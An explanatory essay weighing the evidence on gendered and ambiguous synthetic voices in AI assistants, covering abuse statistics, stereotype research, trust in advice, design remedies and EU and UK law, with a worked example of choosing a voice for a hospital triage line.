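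In the University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa argues that little has changed. Vijeyarasa contrasts Siri with the male-voiced Watson for Oncology, which IBM launched in 2015 to help doctors process medical data. In Vijeyarasa's view, the contrast implies that women serve and men instruct.

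Much of the article concerns abuse. Vijeyarasa argues that female voices, deferential replies and playful deflections teach users that it is acceptable to command, insult and sexualise "her", and that this behaviour could spread to their dealings with real women. The article presents this spread as a risk and cites no study that has observed it.

### Are half of all conversations with machines abusive?

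Vijeyarasa writes that a 2025 study found up to 50% of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive. Carroll's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* identifies the study as an article published that August in the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice*. The article appears to be Gupta and Chhabria's *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures*, an analysis of how AI affects women in the areas of sex and care work, which the journal later included in a 2026 issue. Its abstract contains no count of abusive conversations, so the 50% figure probably comes from earlier work.

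The most likely origin is Sheryl Brahnam, a computer scientist who studied logs of people's conversations with chatbots and similar programs. In an interview with Faggella in *Calling Siri Names?*, she said that about 10% to 50% of interactions were abusive. The interview is undated but mentions an award from 2015.

Brahnam defined abuse very broadly, to include anything that would be unacceptable if said to a person and any use of a program for something other than its purpose. A student who chatted to a teaching program about football instead of the lesson could have counted as abusing it.

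Other writers dropped that definition when they repeated the number. Siegel's *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience* gives the range of 10% to 50% without saying what it includes. Writers who say "up to 50%" also leave out the lower end. There is therefore no good evidence that half of all exchanges are verbally abusive.

Counts from particular systems are more useful. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), at least three people labelled each of 6,837 excerpts from conversations with three programs. At least one labeller saw abuse in 27% of the excerpts, but only 20% of all labels were in the abusive range. *Does how you talk to your AI assistant matter?* (Jeraj, 2021) reports abuse rates of about 5% for Alexa and about 30% for a chatbot called Kuki.

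These figures are hard to compare because researchers count different units (messages, excerpts or whole conversations) and some programs attract people who want to provoke them. The figures do show that abuse is common enough to matter and that most of what people say to these systems isn't abusive.

### Does a female voice attract more abuse?

There is better evidence that a system's apparent gender affects the kind of abuse it receives. In *ConvAbuse*, sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse and sexism another 19%. Alana, a program with a female name and voice, received significantly more of both than a program with no signs of gender. It also received more of both than ELIZA, which had a woman's name but no female voice. But the three programs differed in what they talked about and who used them, so the voice may not be the reason.

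Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) found in logs of text chatbots that users directed more sexual remarks and swear words at chatbots presented as female than at those presented as male. Users also applied negative stereotypes to the female chatbots more often. The stereotypes affected the style of the conversation more than its content.

Vijeyarasa also cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male agent and 2% for a genderless robot. If these figures are typical, giving an agent either gender increases sexual talk, and a female gender increases it more, so changing every assistant's voice from female to male would reduce such talk but not end it.

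Some of the other examples are weaker. Brazil's Bradesco bank reported that its female chatbot received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year, but we can't tell how common harassment was without knowing the total number of messages. Users trained Microsoft's Tay to produce racist and misogynistic slurs within 16 hours, which shows that people enjoy corrupting a chatbot, but not that they did so because they thought of it as female.

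Rudeness may also depend more on the user than on the voice. In an experiment with 40 people, Mahmood and Huang (*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, 2023) found that men interrupted assistants more often than women did, whatever the gender of the voice. Brahnam suggests that some users are testing what a talking machine will do, and that others lose their inhibitions because the usual social signals are missing.

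### Does any of this change how people see women?

Abuse of software matters mainly if it affects people, and the evidence that it does is very thin. Siegel points to studies in which people became more aggressive after venting their anger, which suggests that shouting at Alexa could reinforce aggression instead of relieving it. Siegel also compares assistants with video games that present women as sexual objects. Some studies link long-term play with greater tolerance of sexual harassment, but the results vary, and people who already tolerate harassment may prefer such games.

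Very few experiments come close to the direct test, which would be to measure people's stereotypes before and after they use a gendered assistant. *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (Dogruel and Joeckel, 2024) reports two online experiments, with 140 and 397 people, that tested whether an assistant's male, female or ambiguous voice brought gender stereotypes to mind. The results were mixed, with signs of a small effect from the voice and no sign of one from the conversation topic.

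Dogruel and Joeckel's result can't show whether years of giving orders to a female voice would change anyone's beliefs. A stereotype that comes to mind during a survey may be one the person already held, and it may fade within minutes.

A small effect would also be hard to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two voices, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

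n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per voice. If Dogruel and Joeckel divided their larger sample evenly among three voices, each group had about 132 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.34 or larger. Measuring everyone's beliefs beforehand would reduce the number needed for an effect of 0.1 to about 800 per group, if the first and second scores correlate at .7. A technology company could easily recruit that many people by varying the default voice on new devices for six months, but a university would struggle to do so.

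Comparing British and American attitudes to women would be weak evidence of the effect of Siri's default voice, which was male in Britain and female in the United States. British Siri users could also own an Alexa, which has a female default voice, and many other things affect attitudes to women in the two countries.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the sexualised characters on a commercial voice platform reinforce social biases. Their evidence is how listeners described the voices, and they did not measure whether hearing them changed the listeners' views of women. A voice can match a stereotype without strengthening it, but writers often use "reinforce" for both.

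People who hear a woman's voice answer thousands of factual questions might come to associate women with knowledge. Listeners in one German experiment found a female assistant's voice more competent than a male one, and women spoke up more in meetings when an AI assistant was female. Neither result shows that assistants reduce prejudice, but both are some evidence against the claim that a female voice can only reinforce the belief that women are subordinate.

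### Real workers and their voices

The evidence that people apply vocal stereotypes to each other is much stronger. A job title can even change how the same recording sounds to listeners.

Weirich (2025), in *The Interaction of Gender, Occupation, and Fine Phonetic Detail*, played 130 German listeners the same 20 recordings, in which ten men and ten women each read the sentence "The rabbit eats the carrot". Weirich told some listeners they were hearing kindergarten teachers and others that they were hearing soldiers. The listeners rated each speaker's warmth and competence on seven-point scales.

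Younger listeners, aged about 25 on average, gave the supposed kindergarten teachers 4.51 for warmth and the supposed soldiers 4.19. Older listeners, aged about 50, rated the soldiers warmer, at 4.34 against 4.16 for the teachers. Weirich suggests that older people remember stricter kindergartens and had more contact with soldiers, because Germany had compulsory military service for men until 2011. The job title made no difference to competence ratings, and Weirich reports no sign that it affected men's and women's voices differently. Job stereotypes can therefore differ between generations, and a voice that one listener thinks suits a carer may not seem right to another.

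Weirich also recorded 36 people working in kindergartens, the armed forces and leadership positions. Average pitch did not differ between the occupations. The kindergarten teachers pronounced some vowels in a way that can result from smiling, so they may sound slightly different from the other groups.

A voice can also affect a person's prospects at work. Several earlier studies found that listeners considered gay-sounding men less suitable for managerial jobs than straight-sounding men. For *Do They Sound Gay?* (Fasoli and Teasdale, 2025), 113 British participants judged two male managers for promotion to three senior advisory roles. Both men spoke Italian, and one sounded gay to British listeners. These are the average suitability scores, with higher numbers meaning a better fit:

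| Senior role | Gay-sounding candidate | Straight-sounding candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotypically feminine | 5.58 | 4.41 |
| Neutral | 5.02 | 5.30 |
| Stereotypically masculine | 4.51 | 4.79 |

The difference was significant only for the feminine role. Participants thought the gay-sounding candidate was kinder and more sociable, which explained much of his advantage in that role. They did not think he was less assertive or capable. Both men were already successful managers, and Fasoli and Teasdale suggest that this may have protected the gay-sounding candidate from the usual penalty.

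Being favoured for a stereotypically feminine role can still limit a man's career. If listeners consistently see one man as ideal for staff welfare and another as ideal for everything else, the first will have fewer ways to reach senior jobs. Open hostility didn't cause the advantage in the feminine role, because it was strongest among participants with the least prejudice against gay men. But most participants were young women with no experience of recruitment, and none had to decide who got a job.

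Listeners make judgements like these about children too. Garnham and colleagues, who also studied predictions of children's future jobs, had 99 parents and teachers listen to altered recordings of unfamiliar nine-year-olds and rate their ability at school subjects. Boys with more feminine voices were rated 3.75 out of 5 for science, computing and mathematics, compared with 4.11 for boys with average voices. Boys with more masculine voices were rated lower than boys with average voices by about the same amount in art, literacy and music.

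Girls with masculine voices were also at a disadvantage in the feminine subjects, but their voices made no difference in science, computing and mathematics. Garnham and colleagues think that decades of campaigns to encourage girls in science may explain the lack of an effect there. If so, such campaigns can weaken the stereotypes attached to a voice, at least the ones they address.

They also cite a long-term study in which parents' early expectations about suitable jobs correlated strongly with their children's later careers. So a child's voice could, in principle, affect an adult's expectations and eventually the child's choice of work. Nobody has tested this whole sequence, though. The adults also judged from only one spoken sentence, whereas a teacher would have much better evidence, such as a year of the child's mathematics homework.

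The evidence on human speakers and on machine voices agrees most closely about accent. Fasoli and Teasdale cite a review showing that people often discriminate against speakers with non-standard accents. TutorBot's students also gave its Spanish-accented voices lower ratings.

None of this shows that synthetic voices make things worse for workers. People judged one another by voice long before Siri, so an experimenter would have to show that listeners judge a male receptionist more harshly after a month of hearing only female automated ones. Voice-based AI would affect workers more directly if employers used speech models to assess applicants. Holtermann and colleagues found that some of these models choose more stereotypical jobs for speakers whose gender they can hear, but the study did not test real hiring.

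Voice actors face the most immediate harm. The casting call for ChatGPT's voices reportedly asked for actors who sounded between 25 and 45. An actor who sounded 60 would have lost that opportunity because of the company's preference, even if the voices never led any user to form a stereotype.

### Trusting the wrong advice

The third proposed harm is to users, who might ignore a correct warning because the voice sounds too young, or follow a mistaken one because it sounds like a confident man. Either error could be serious in medicine, even if the voice changes only a few people's decisions.

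Suppose a more trusted voice raises the share of users who follow a program's advice by some amount, and that the advice is right with probability *p*. The average effect on each user is then:

change in share who follow × (p × benefit of good advice − (1 − p) × cost of bad advice)

If the program is right 90% of the time and a new voice persuades another 3% of its 100,000 users to follow its advice, 2,700 of them follow good advice and 300 follow bad advice. The change does more good than harm unless each mistake does over nine times as much harm as each correct answer does good. Wrongly telling someone with chest pain to stay at home could easily do that much harm, whereas a bad film recommendation would not.

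A voice's gender or apparent age doesn't indicate whether a particular piece of advice is right, so if the voice changes users' trust at all, it will probably change it for good and bad advice alike. Users need to trust the program more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and choosing a different stock voice can't bring that about.

The existing experiments, Goodman's and Watkins's, gave people only correct advice. They could therefore detect people trusting good advice too little, but not the other half of this harm, which is people trusting bad advice too much. In Goodman's experiment, which was more tightly controlled, the voice made little difference to people's willingness to follow the advice.

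In the telephone experiment on political persuasion, the voice's gender made no meaningful difference overall, which is also reassuring. But this result may not carry over to medical advice, which patients are often less able to judge than voters are to judge an argument about welfare spending.

The harm may also differ between groups of users. If drivers trust a car more when its voice matches their gender, a single male voice would lead women to trust the car less than men do. This would leave women worse off if the car is safe and perhaps better off if it isn't. A useful experiment would give people both correct and incorrect advice in several voices, record what they did, and report the mistakes separately for each group.

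### Voices that nobody hears

Voices can disappear from public use only if developers leave them out, and there is good evidence that developers leave some out. De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026) note that some common speech datasets contain only the voices of cisgender women and men, meaning those whose gender matches their sex at birth. Alexa's narrow range of voices and the mostly white-sounding voices that Ross and colleagues got from a commercial tool also suggest this.

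As more organisations replace human speakers with synthetic voices, people could hear less variety in public, and a standard voice might begin to sound like the only professional one. For example, a railway station that used to have several announcers, with different ages and accents, might now have one synthetic voice. This harm is plausible, but showing it would require measuring what the public heard before and after the change, which none of these studies did.

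The harm is clearest for people who can't speak and use a device to talk. According to Lady Science's *Talking Like a “Princess”*, parents of non-speaking white boys more often talked about how easily they had chosen a "natural" voice for their child, so other families evidently found it harder. A Black teenage girl who has to speak in the voice of a white adult is harmed every time she talks, even if no listener stereotypes her. Companies such as VocaliD have responded by collecting recordings from a wider range of people to make customised voices.

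Voice cloning and large commercial libraries are also the best reason to doubt this harm, because they have probably made a wider variety of voices available than ever before. But the public may not hear that variety, because companies search the libraries by label and most people keep the default voice. Custom voices could also be too expensive for the families who need them most.

### The case for giving people the voice they expect

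Companies answer all these complaints by saying that they give customers what they like. Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, reports that assistants default to a woman's voice because most people prefer one. *The Default Gender in AI Assistant Technologies*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, describes the commercial argument that if customers want assistants that sound like women, companies can increase their profits by supplying them.

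The argument is more persuasive when health is at stake instead of profit. A medication reminder works only if the patient keeps it switched on. Suppose an 80-year-old man living alone finds a woman's voice comforting and a man's voice intrusive. If he turns off a reminder that uses a man's voice, he may miss his tablets. A designer who insists on that voice anyway is putting a frail person's health at risk for a social reform, and the evidence that the reform would help women is weak.

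Some experiments also found that matching helps. WordBot's users learned more words when the voice's gender fitted the object, and people in Tay's experiments preferred robots whose gender suited the job. A preference for female voices also need not involve contempt for women. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* cites studies in which people heard women's voices as gentler, kinder and more caring, and it is reasonable to want kindness when ill.

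In *Are Female Chatbots More Empathic?*, Jung and Bozzon (2023) ask whether designers should give chatbots feminine identities so that people respond to them with more empathy. They treat this as a trade-off, because a chatbot can gain people's sympathy by sounding like a woman but may also reinforce the idea that sympathy is women's work.

Small effects weaken the case for matching a voice's gender to job stereotypes. If voice gender hardly affects trust in medical advice, a mismatch does users little harm and a match brings designers little benefit. A company can't cite the small effects to show that its female assistant is harmless and then claim large benefits from making it female. The evidence on care also comes mostly from ratings and stated intentions, so it doesn't show that patients took more of their medicine because a woman's voice reminded them.

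Designers can often provide the comfort without relying on a voice's gender. In the Italian experiment, voice quality affected healthcare ratings more than gender did, and in the sales calls tone had an effect of its own while gender did not. A kind male voice may therefore satisfy most people who want a carer who sounds kind.

The preference may partly be a product of earlier choices. After more than a decade of female assistants, people may expect an assistant to sound like a woman because that is what they are used to, so the companies that chose those defaults can't treat that expectation as independent proof that they chose correctly. A firm could also check what lies behind the preference. Pinelli and colleagues measured hostile sexism (openly negative attitudes towards women) as well as the gender people thought appropriate for an agent. If the demand for a female assistant comes mainly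 from people with such attitudes, it is harder to describe as a wish for comfort.

Another objection is ethical and doesn't depend on any of these measurements. If a hospital hired only women as receptionists because callers liked them, most people would say it was discriminating on its callers' behalf. The callers' comfort wouldn't justify turning away a qualified man. On this view, a company that gives every virtual receptionist a female voice is catering to the same prejudice.

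The comparison with hiring discrimination is imperfect, because choosing a male or female voice for software doesn't turn down a human applicant for the job the software does. The people with a comparable complaint are voice actors whom a company rejects because of how it thinks a receptionist or a guard should sound. For everyone else, the objection depends on whether the voice changes how people treat real women and men, and that is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

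It also matters who chooses the voice, because the argument from comfort supports a patient's choice much better than a supplier's. A patient who picks a woman's voice for a private reminder affects almost nobody else and has a strong claim to be left alone. A supplier that gives all its virtual nurses female voices and all its virtual guards male ones is deciding for millions of people, many of whom never expressed a preference.

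## What can designers and regulators do?

Most people never change an assistant's default voice, so it reaches more people than any other voice the company offers. In 2019, UNESCO recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and look into a machine voice neither male nor female. The large companies have since changed how people get a voice, but their main assistants still mostly sound male or female.

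### How the defaults changed

Google product manager Brant Ward said the company originally chose a female voice because early text-to-speech software worked better with one, according to The Next Web's *Google thinks it wasn't sexist* (2019). That September, Google added a second voice in nine countries. Ward (2019) wrote in *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries* that new users there would get one of two voices at random, "red" or "orange", and that the settings would show voices as colours without gender labels. By 2021, Google was assigning voices the same way on its Nest speakers, and described the red voice as traditionally female-sounding.

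In April 2021, Apple announced that Siri no longer had a default voice and that users would choose one when setting up a device (Apple, 2021). American English had two male and two female voices to choose from, according to The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default*. Amazon gave Alexa a masculine voice in mid-2021, as Digital Trends reports.

By late 2026, several assistants asked users to choose a voice. People pick one when they first talk to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* describes the nine main options by temperament, such as "Composed and direct" or "Calm and affirming". Google's newest home assistant offers ten voices named after plants. 9to5Google's *Google Home trick lets you enable the new Gemini voices immediately* lists three as "higher", three as "deeper" and four as "mid-range". These labels don't mention gender, but pitch is one of the main cues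 people use to judge it, so many users will guess which voices sound like women.

Amazon labels the voices in the newest version of Alexa by gender, with four masculine and four feminine, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. People who miss the original voice can select "Feminine 2, relaxed", which Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* describes as an enhanced version of it. The newest Siri has seven American and four British voices, and MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) reports that users of recent, expensive devices can also adjust its speed and expressiveness.

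The Google app still reads search results in a feminine voice called Cosmo by default, according to Make Tech Easier's *Change Voices on Google Apps*.

### Voices that businesses choose for other people

Someone who phones a bank or clinic usually can't choose the voice that answers. A business that builds a telephone agent with Salesforce's software and doesn't select a voice gets the default for its locale. The choice can also be narrow, as all four Finnish voices that Salesforce lists for its default voice model are male.

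Some suppliers recommend particular voices for particular jobs. ElevenLabs' *Conversational voice design* recommends a voice called Jessica Anne Bogart for wellness coaches and Stuart, an Australian man's voice, for technical assistance. Salesforce goes against the stereotype by calling Monika, a female voice, ideal for vehicle support. These few examples don't prove a pattern, but a developer in a hurry may follow the supplier's suggestion.

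The ages on offer are more clearly uneven. ElevenLabs' *Default Voices* gave a gender and an age for each of 48 voices in November 2025, including "legacy" voices that remained available but would not get priority support in future models:

| Voices | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 female | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 31 male | 11 | 15 | 5 |

About 70% of the female voices were young, compared with 35% of the male voices. A business that wanted an older woman's voice would have had to search the company's wider library or design one.

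OpenAI now lets developers create a voice from a written description, which can include an age and a "feminine" presentation. Its sample description for a customer support assistant specifies an adult with an American accent, a mid-range pitch and a warm tone, but no gender. A developer who copies it leaves the gender up to the model. Since corrective phrases in prompts can have unpredictable effects, it is safer to state the intended gender and listen to the result. OpenAI also advises developers to change one quality at a time and compare the voices on the same short passage, as in a careful experiment.

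### Six possible remedies

Designers have proposed several ways to weaken the link between jobs and voices. These methods have different purposes, so evidence against one may have little bearing on another.

| Remedy | Intended change | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender-ambiguous voice | Fewer people hear a man or a woman | People assign a gender less often, but tend to rate the voice lower |
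| Voice against the stereotype | People get used to women and men in unexpected roles | Some loss of credibility for very feminine assistants on masculine tasks |
| Choice without a default | The company stops favouring one gender | Little evidence about what users choose or learn |
| Rotating voices | No job has a single kind of voice | No single voice was best in a large set of sales calls |
| More ages and accents | More kinds of people can be heard | Accent can affect ratings strongly |
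| Openly artificial voice | Nobody mistakes the program for a person | People often rate machine-like voices lower |

### Are ambiguous voices merely unfamiliar?

The most direct evidence on gender-ambiguous voices comes from *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024), which reports five experiments with 3,684 adults. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. People rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. The ambiguous voices made listeners uneasy, which affected their opinion of the products.

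Low familiarity with ambiguous voices explained the results best, so the researchers conclude that more exposure can overcome the initial reaction. If they are right, rejecting these voices because of today's ratings would help keep them unfamiliar. But the first company to adopt one would face that initial reaction, and its competitors would benefit later, once customers had got used to the sound. A navigation app would be a sensible place to start, because people use it often and a slight dislike of the voice does little harm.

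It is also possible that many ambiguous voices are simply not very good. De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing Ambiguity*, played six of them to 222 people in the UK, with equal numbers of men, women and nonbinary people. Each voice introduced itself as a robot tour guide. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales, where a higher aversion score is worse:

| Voice | Humanlike | Trustworthy | Comforting | Aversion |
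| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam | 1.84 | 3.72 | 2.55 | 4.46 |
| Can_1 | 2.09 | 4.10 | 3.19 | 3.94 |
| Can_2 | 2.73 | 4.26 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Mini | 2.75 | 3.93 | 3.60 | 3.92 |
| Blue | 3.38 | 4.47 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Fable | 5.42 | 5.34 | 5.00 | 2.13 |

The more human each of the six voices sounded, the more comforting people found it, without exception. The ranking for trust was almost the same. Better speech technology might therefore remove much of the dislike without making the voices less ambiguous.

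Fable's success is hard to interpret, though. It was the only voice with a British accent, which British listeners may have preferred, and its pitch of 124 hertz is close to an average man's. De Cet (2026) reports in *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, that listeners in a separate check consistently heard only three of the six voices as ambiguous. Sam, the voice most evenly balanced between masculine and feminine, had the worst ratings on every scale.

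### The listeners these voices are supposed to include

In *Hearing Ambiguity*, nonbinary listeners trusted gender-ambiguous voices less than men and women did and found them less humanlike, although companies often present such voices as a way to include nonbinary people. The differences were small. The listener's gender accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust, compared with about 21% for the choice of voice.

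The differences between groups are probably less certain than the statistics suggest, because the analysis seems to treat each person's six ratings as if they came from six different people. Someone who dislikes all synthetic voices would then count six times.

The researchers also told half of the participants beforehand that the voices were ambiguous. According to the discussion in the paper and the later thesis, this made nonbinary listeners trust the voices even less. But in the detailed results, trust was lowest among nonbinary listeners who had *not* been told. Designers therefore shouldn't cite this experiment as a reason to keep quiet about a voice's ambiguity.

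An earlier survey was more encouraging. According to De Cet and colleagues, Danielescu and colleagues developed Sam with nonbinary and transgender people and found that nonbinary respondents rated it highly for trust and intelligence. That survey compared Sam with a masculine and a feminine voice, while the 2025 experiment compared it with five other ambiguous voices, most of which sounded more human. People can welcome Sam as an alternative to masculine and feminine voices and still think it the worst of the six ambiguous ones.

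De Cet concludes that ambiguous voices can make people less likely to assign a gender, but that representing nonbinary people requires voices made with them. In one experiment supporting the first point, 180 people heard a robot described as a security guard, a secretary or a tour guide, and then drew it. They were less likely to give the robot a gender when its voice was ambiguous. Some still imagined the tour guide as male, perhaps because they assume robots are male by default. This might not happen with a telephone agent, since listeners may not picture a robot.

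Opinions also differ between countries. In De Cet's earlier interviews, Swedish participants disliked female voices for cleaning robots because they reinforced a stereotype, while Italian participants found female voices kinder and more pleasant for assistance. A company that tests a voice only in Sweden could misjudge how people in Italy will react to it.

### Choice, rotation and the other remedies

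Male voices seem to lose less credibility than very feminine voices when they are used in roles that go against the stereotype. A company that considered only this loss would add male voices to caring roles and leave security roles unchanged. That would reduce one stereotype but also give women's voices a smaller share of the work overall.

Asking users to choose is fairer to people who want a particular voice, and the company no longer has to decide for everyone. But if most people choose a woman's voice, they will hear much the same thing as before. Choice also works badly on shared devices. On Google's home assistant, one selection applies to everyone in the home, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

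Assigning voices at random spreads exposure more evenly, and Google could have used it to study whether the red and orange voices affected people differently. Ward wrote only that people "don't always stick with the voice they've been using".

Rotation goes further by giving the same user different voices over time. Since Jia and colleagues found no single best voice for sales calls, a company might lose little by using several. However, they didn't test whether hearing different voices weakens stereotypes. Frequent changes could also confuse people who rely on recognising an assistant's voice.

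Changing a voice's gender is harder in some languages. In Thai, men and women use different words for "I" and different polite particles at the ends of sentences, so changing the voice's gender without changing the text would sound wrong. A developer in the forum thread *Gemini Live API Default Voice* therefore needed to know which voice the software was using.

Offering voices with more ages and accents is the best remedy for the narrow range that people hear. OpenAI is adding voices in more accents, dialects and languages, according to *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*. A wider range doesn't guarantee fair use. If a bank gives its investment service a standard accent and its complaints line a regional one, it has increased variety but also created a new stereotype.

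A short spoken notice is a better way to tell callers they are talking to AI than an openly artificial voice. A robotic sound might stop people from mistaking a program for a person, but it is unreliable and makes speech less pleasant, and people can still hear a gender in it.

### Choosing a voice for a hospital triage line

Suppose a hospital wants a program to answer calls about symptoms and advise each caller to go to the emergency department, book an appointment or stay at home. A nurse reviews uncertain cases. Most of the staff think the voice should sound like a kind woman in her thirties.

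The hospital should first decide what the voice has to do. Callers need to understand the questions, describe embarrassing symptoms, act on correct advice and object when the advice seems wrong. Asking whether the voice "sounds like a nurse" mostly measures how well it matches people's idea of a nurse, not whether it meets these needs.

The hospital could then make at least three female and three male voices, covering more than one apparent age, with the same accent, pace and script. A small group of listeners should first say what gender and age they hear in each voice.

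The hospital could include an ambiguous voice in this early test, but it should need especially strong results to be used beyond it, because a frightened person with chest pain shouldn't have to get used to an unfamiliar kind of voice. The hospital could introduce the ambiguous voice in its appointment reminders instead.

Next, a larger group could rate the voices using the questionnaire in *Hearing Ambiguity*. Its 24 items include whether a voice seems reliable, calming or frustrating. The ratings can help the hospital discard bad voices, but high ratings don't show that callers will act sensibly.

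For that, the hospital needs simulated calls. Goodman's experiment on medical advice is a useful model, but this test should include some wrong advice. Researchers could record whether callers can repeat the instructions, what symptoms they leave out, how often they ask for a human, and whether they would follow each recommendation. These invented results show why the average isn't enough:

| Result | Voice A | Voice B |
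| --- | --- | --- |
| Men who follow correct advice to seek emergency care | 92% | 95% |
| Women who follow correct advice to seek emergency care | 92% | 89% |
| All callers who follow wrong advice to stay at home | 40% | 46% |

If equal numbers of men and women call, both voices persuade 92% of callers to follow correct emergency advice. But with Voice B, the share of women who follow it is six percentage points lower than the share of men, and Voice B also makes more people follow dangerous advice. The hospital should choose Voice A even if callers say they prefer Voice B.

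### Which differences should count as a problem?

Before it sees the results, the hospital should decide how large a difference between voices it will accept. It could reject any voice that, compared with the best alternative, makes a group of callers more than three percentage points less likely to follow correct emergency advice. It could set a similar limit for following wrong advice. Differences in how much callers like a voice, or in how well they think it suits healthcare, would count only if they also affected what callers did.

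The groups should include men, women and nonbinary people, several age bands, people with hearing loss, and people who speak the local language as a second language. Older callers matter especially, because they may use the line more and may find quick speech hard to follow. The hospital should also look at combinations of these groups, since a voice could work well for older people overall and for women overall but badly for older women.

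Ruling out a small difference takes a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of showing that one voice is no more than *d* worse than another, when a share *p* of callers follow the advice with either voice, the hospital needs roughly this many people per voice:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

If 90% follow the advice and the limit is three percentage points, a test needs about 1,235 people per voice. Testing two voices separately in four groups of listeners would take nearly 10,000 people, or about 3,560 with a limit of five points.

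Most hospitals can't run a test of that size before release. They could share the work with other hospitals, or run a smaller test and then keep collecting data. If a male and a female voice both pass, the program could assign one at random to each new caller and use it again if that person calls back. The hospital could then check whether the voice affects who arrives for emergency care. Random assignment would also avoid presenting every virtual nurse as a woman.

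The program should say at the start that it is AI and offer a way to reach a person. It shouldn't begin with a menu of voices, because that would delay urgent calls. Callers who find the voice hard to follow could ask for another one at any point.

### What the law requires for users

In the European Union, the AI Act would cover the triage line. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design conversational AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies equally to male, female and ambiguous voices.

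The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's age or disability, when they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A company might break this rule if it used a frightened child's voice to push older people into ruinous purchases, but giving a shopping assistant a pleasant voice would not break it.

The EU AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Providers of high-risk systems have to identify foreseeable risks to health and fundamental rights, check their data for harmful bias and make human oversight possible. A voice that made women less likely to seek urgent care would be a risk they had to address. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage. Providers therefore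 have to check which date applies to their product.

Data-protection law deals mainly with the caller's voice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable caller is personal data, and what the caller says about symptoms is health data, which has extra protection. The hospital needs a legal basis for keeping this data and should collect no more than it needs. Testing has to follow the same rules, because a list of participants with hearing loss is also health data.

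The regulation doesn't cover a wholly invented voice, because the data isn't about any person. If the voice copies an identifiable actor, the actor has rights over the recordings.

A hospital could let callers choose which voice answers them, which avoids the problems of guessing each caller's sex from their speech and answering in a matching voice. Under the AI Act, sorting people by their biometric data can bring a duty to inform them and, for protected characteristics, the high-risk rules. The guess would also sometimes be wrong, and a woman with a deep voice might dislike being treated as a man.

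Equality law covers some unequal service even when nobody intended it. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bars service providers from applying a practice to everyone if it puts people of one sex, age group or ethnicity at a particular disadvantage, unless the provider can justify it. Using Voice B might be prohibited if the hospital knew about the gap and had an equally good alternative. The Act also requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, such as a text version for callers who can't hear the program.

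EU directives prohibit discrimination by sex and ethnic origin in access to services. They don't cover age, although many member states have their own laws that do. A voice that older callers couldn't follow might therefore be unlawful in one country and permitted in another.

### Rules about the voice's persona

None of these laws specifies a gender or age for synthetic voices. A company can give every virtual nurse a woman's voice and every virtual guard a man's without breaking a specific rule, as long as users get an equal and safe service. Employment law doesn't cover these programs because it protects human applicants.

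The clearest official guidance on stereotypes is UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted. It recommends that governments keep gender stereotypes out of AI systems and find and correct those already there. This covers a product range that always uses women's voices for assisting and men's for instructing. But the recommendation isn't binding, so a user can't sue a company for ignoring it.

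British public bodies come closest to having a legal duty about persona. When making decisions, they must consider the need to eliminate discrimination and to tackle prejudice between groups. A public hospital that gave all its virtual nurses female voices without considering those needs could face a legal challenge. It could still choose female voices after considering them properly.

Regulators can restrict stereotypes directly. Since 2019, British advertising rules have prohibited gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. An advertisement in which a female-voiced assistant cheerfully accepted insults could break these rules, but they wouldn't apply to the same assistant doing so in someone's home.

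A similar rule for products would be difficult to enforce with so little evidence that a default voice changes how people treat women. Regulators also have no good reason to require ambiguous voices, which many listeners, including some nonbinary people, currently dislike. They could more easily require large suppliers to publish their default voices, the gender and age labels in their libraries, and how many users change the voice. Public hospitals can require test results by sex and age in their software purchase contracts without a new law.
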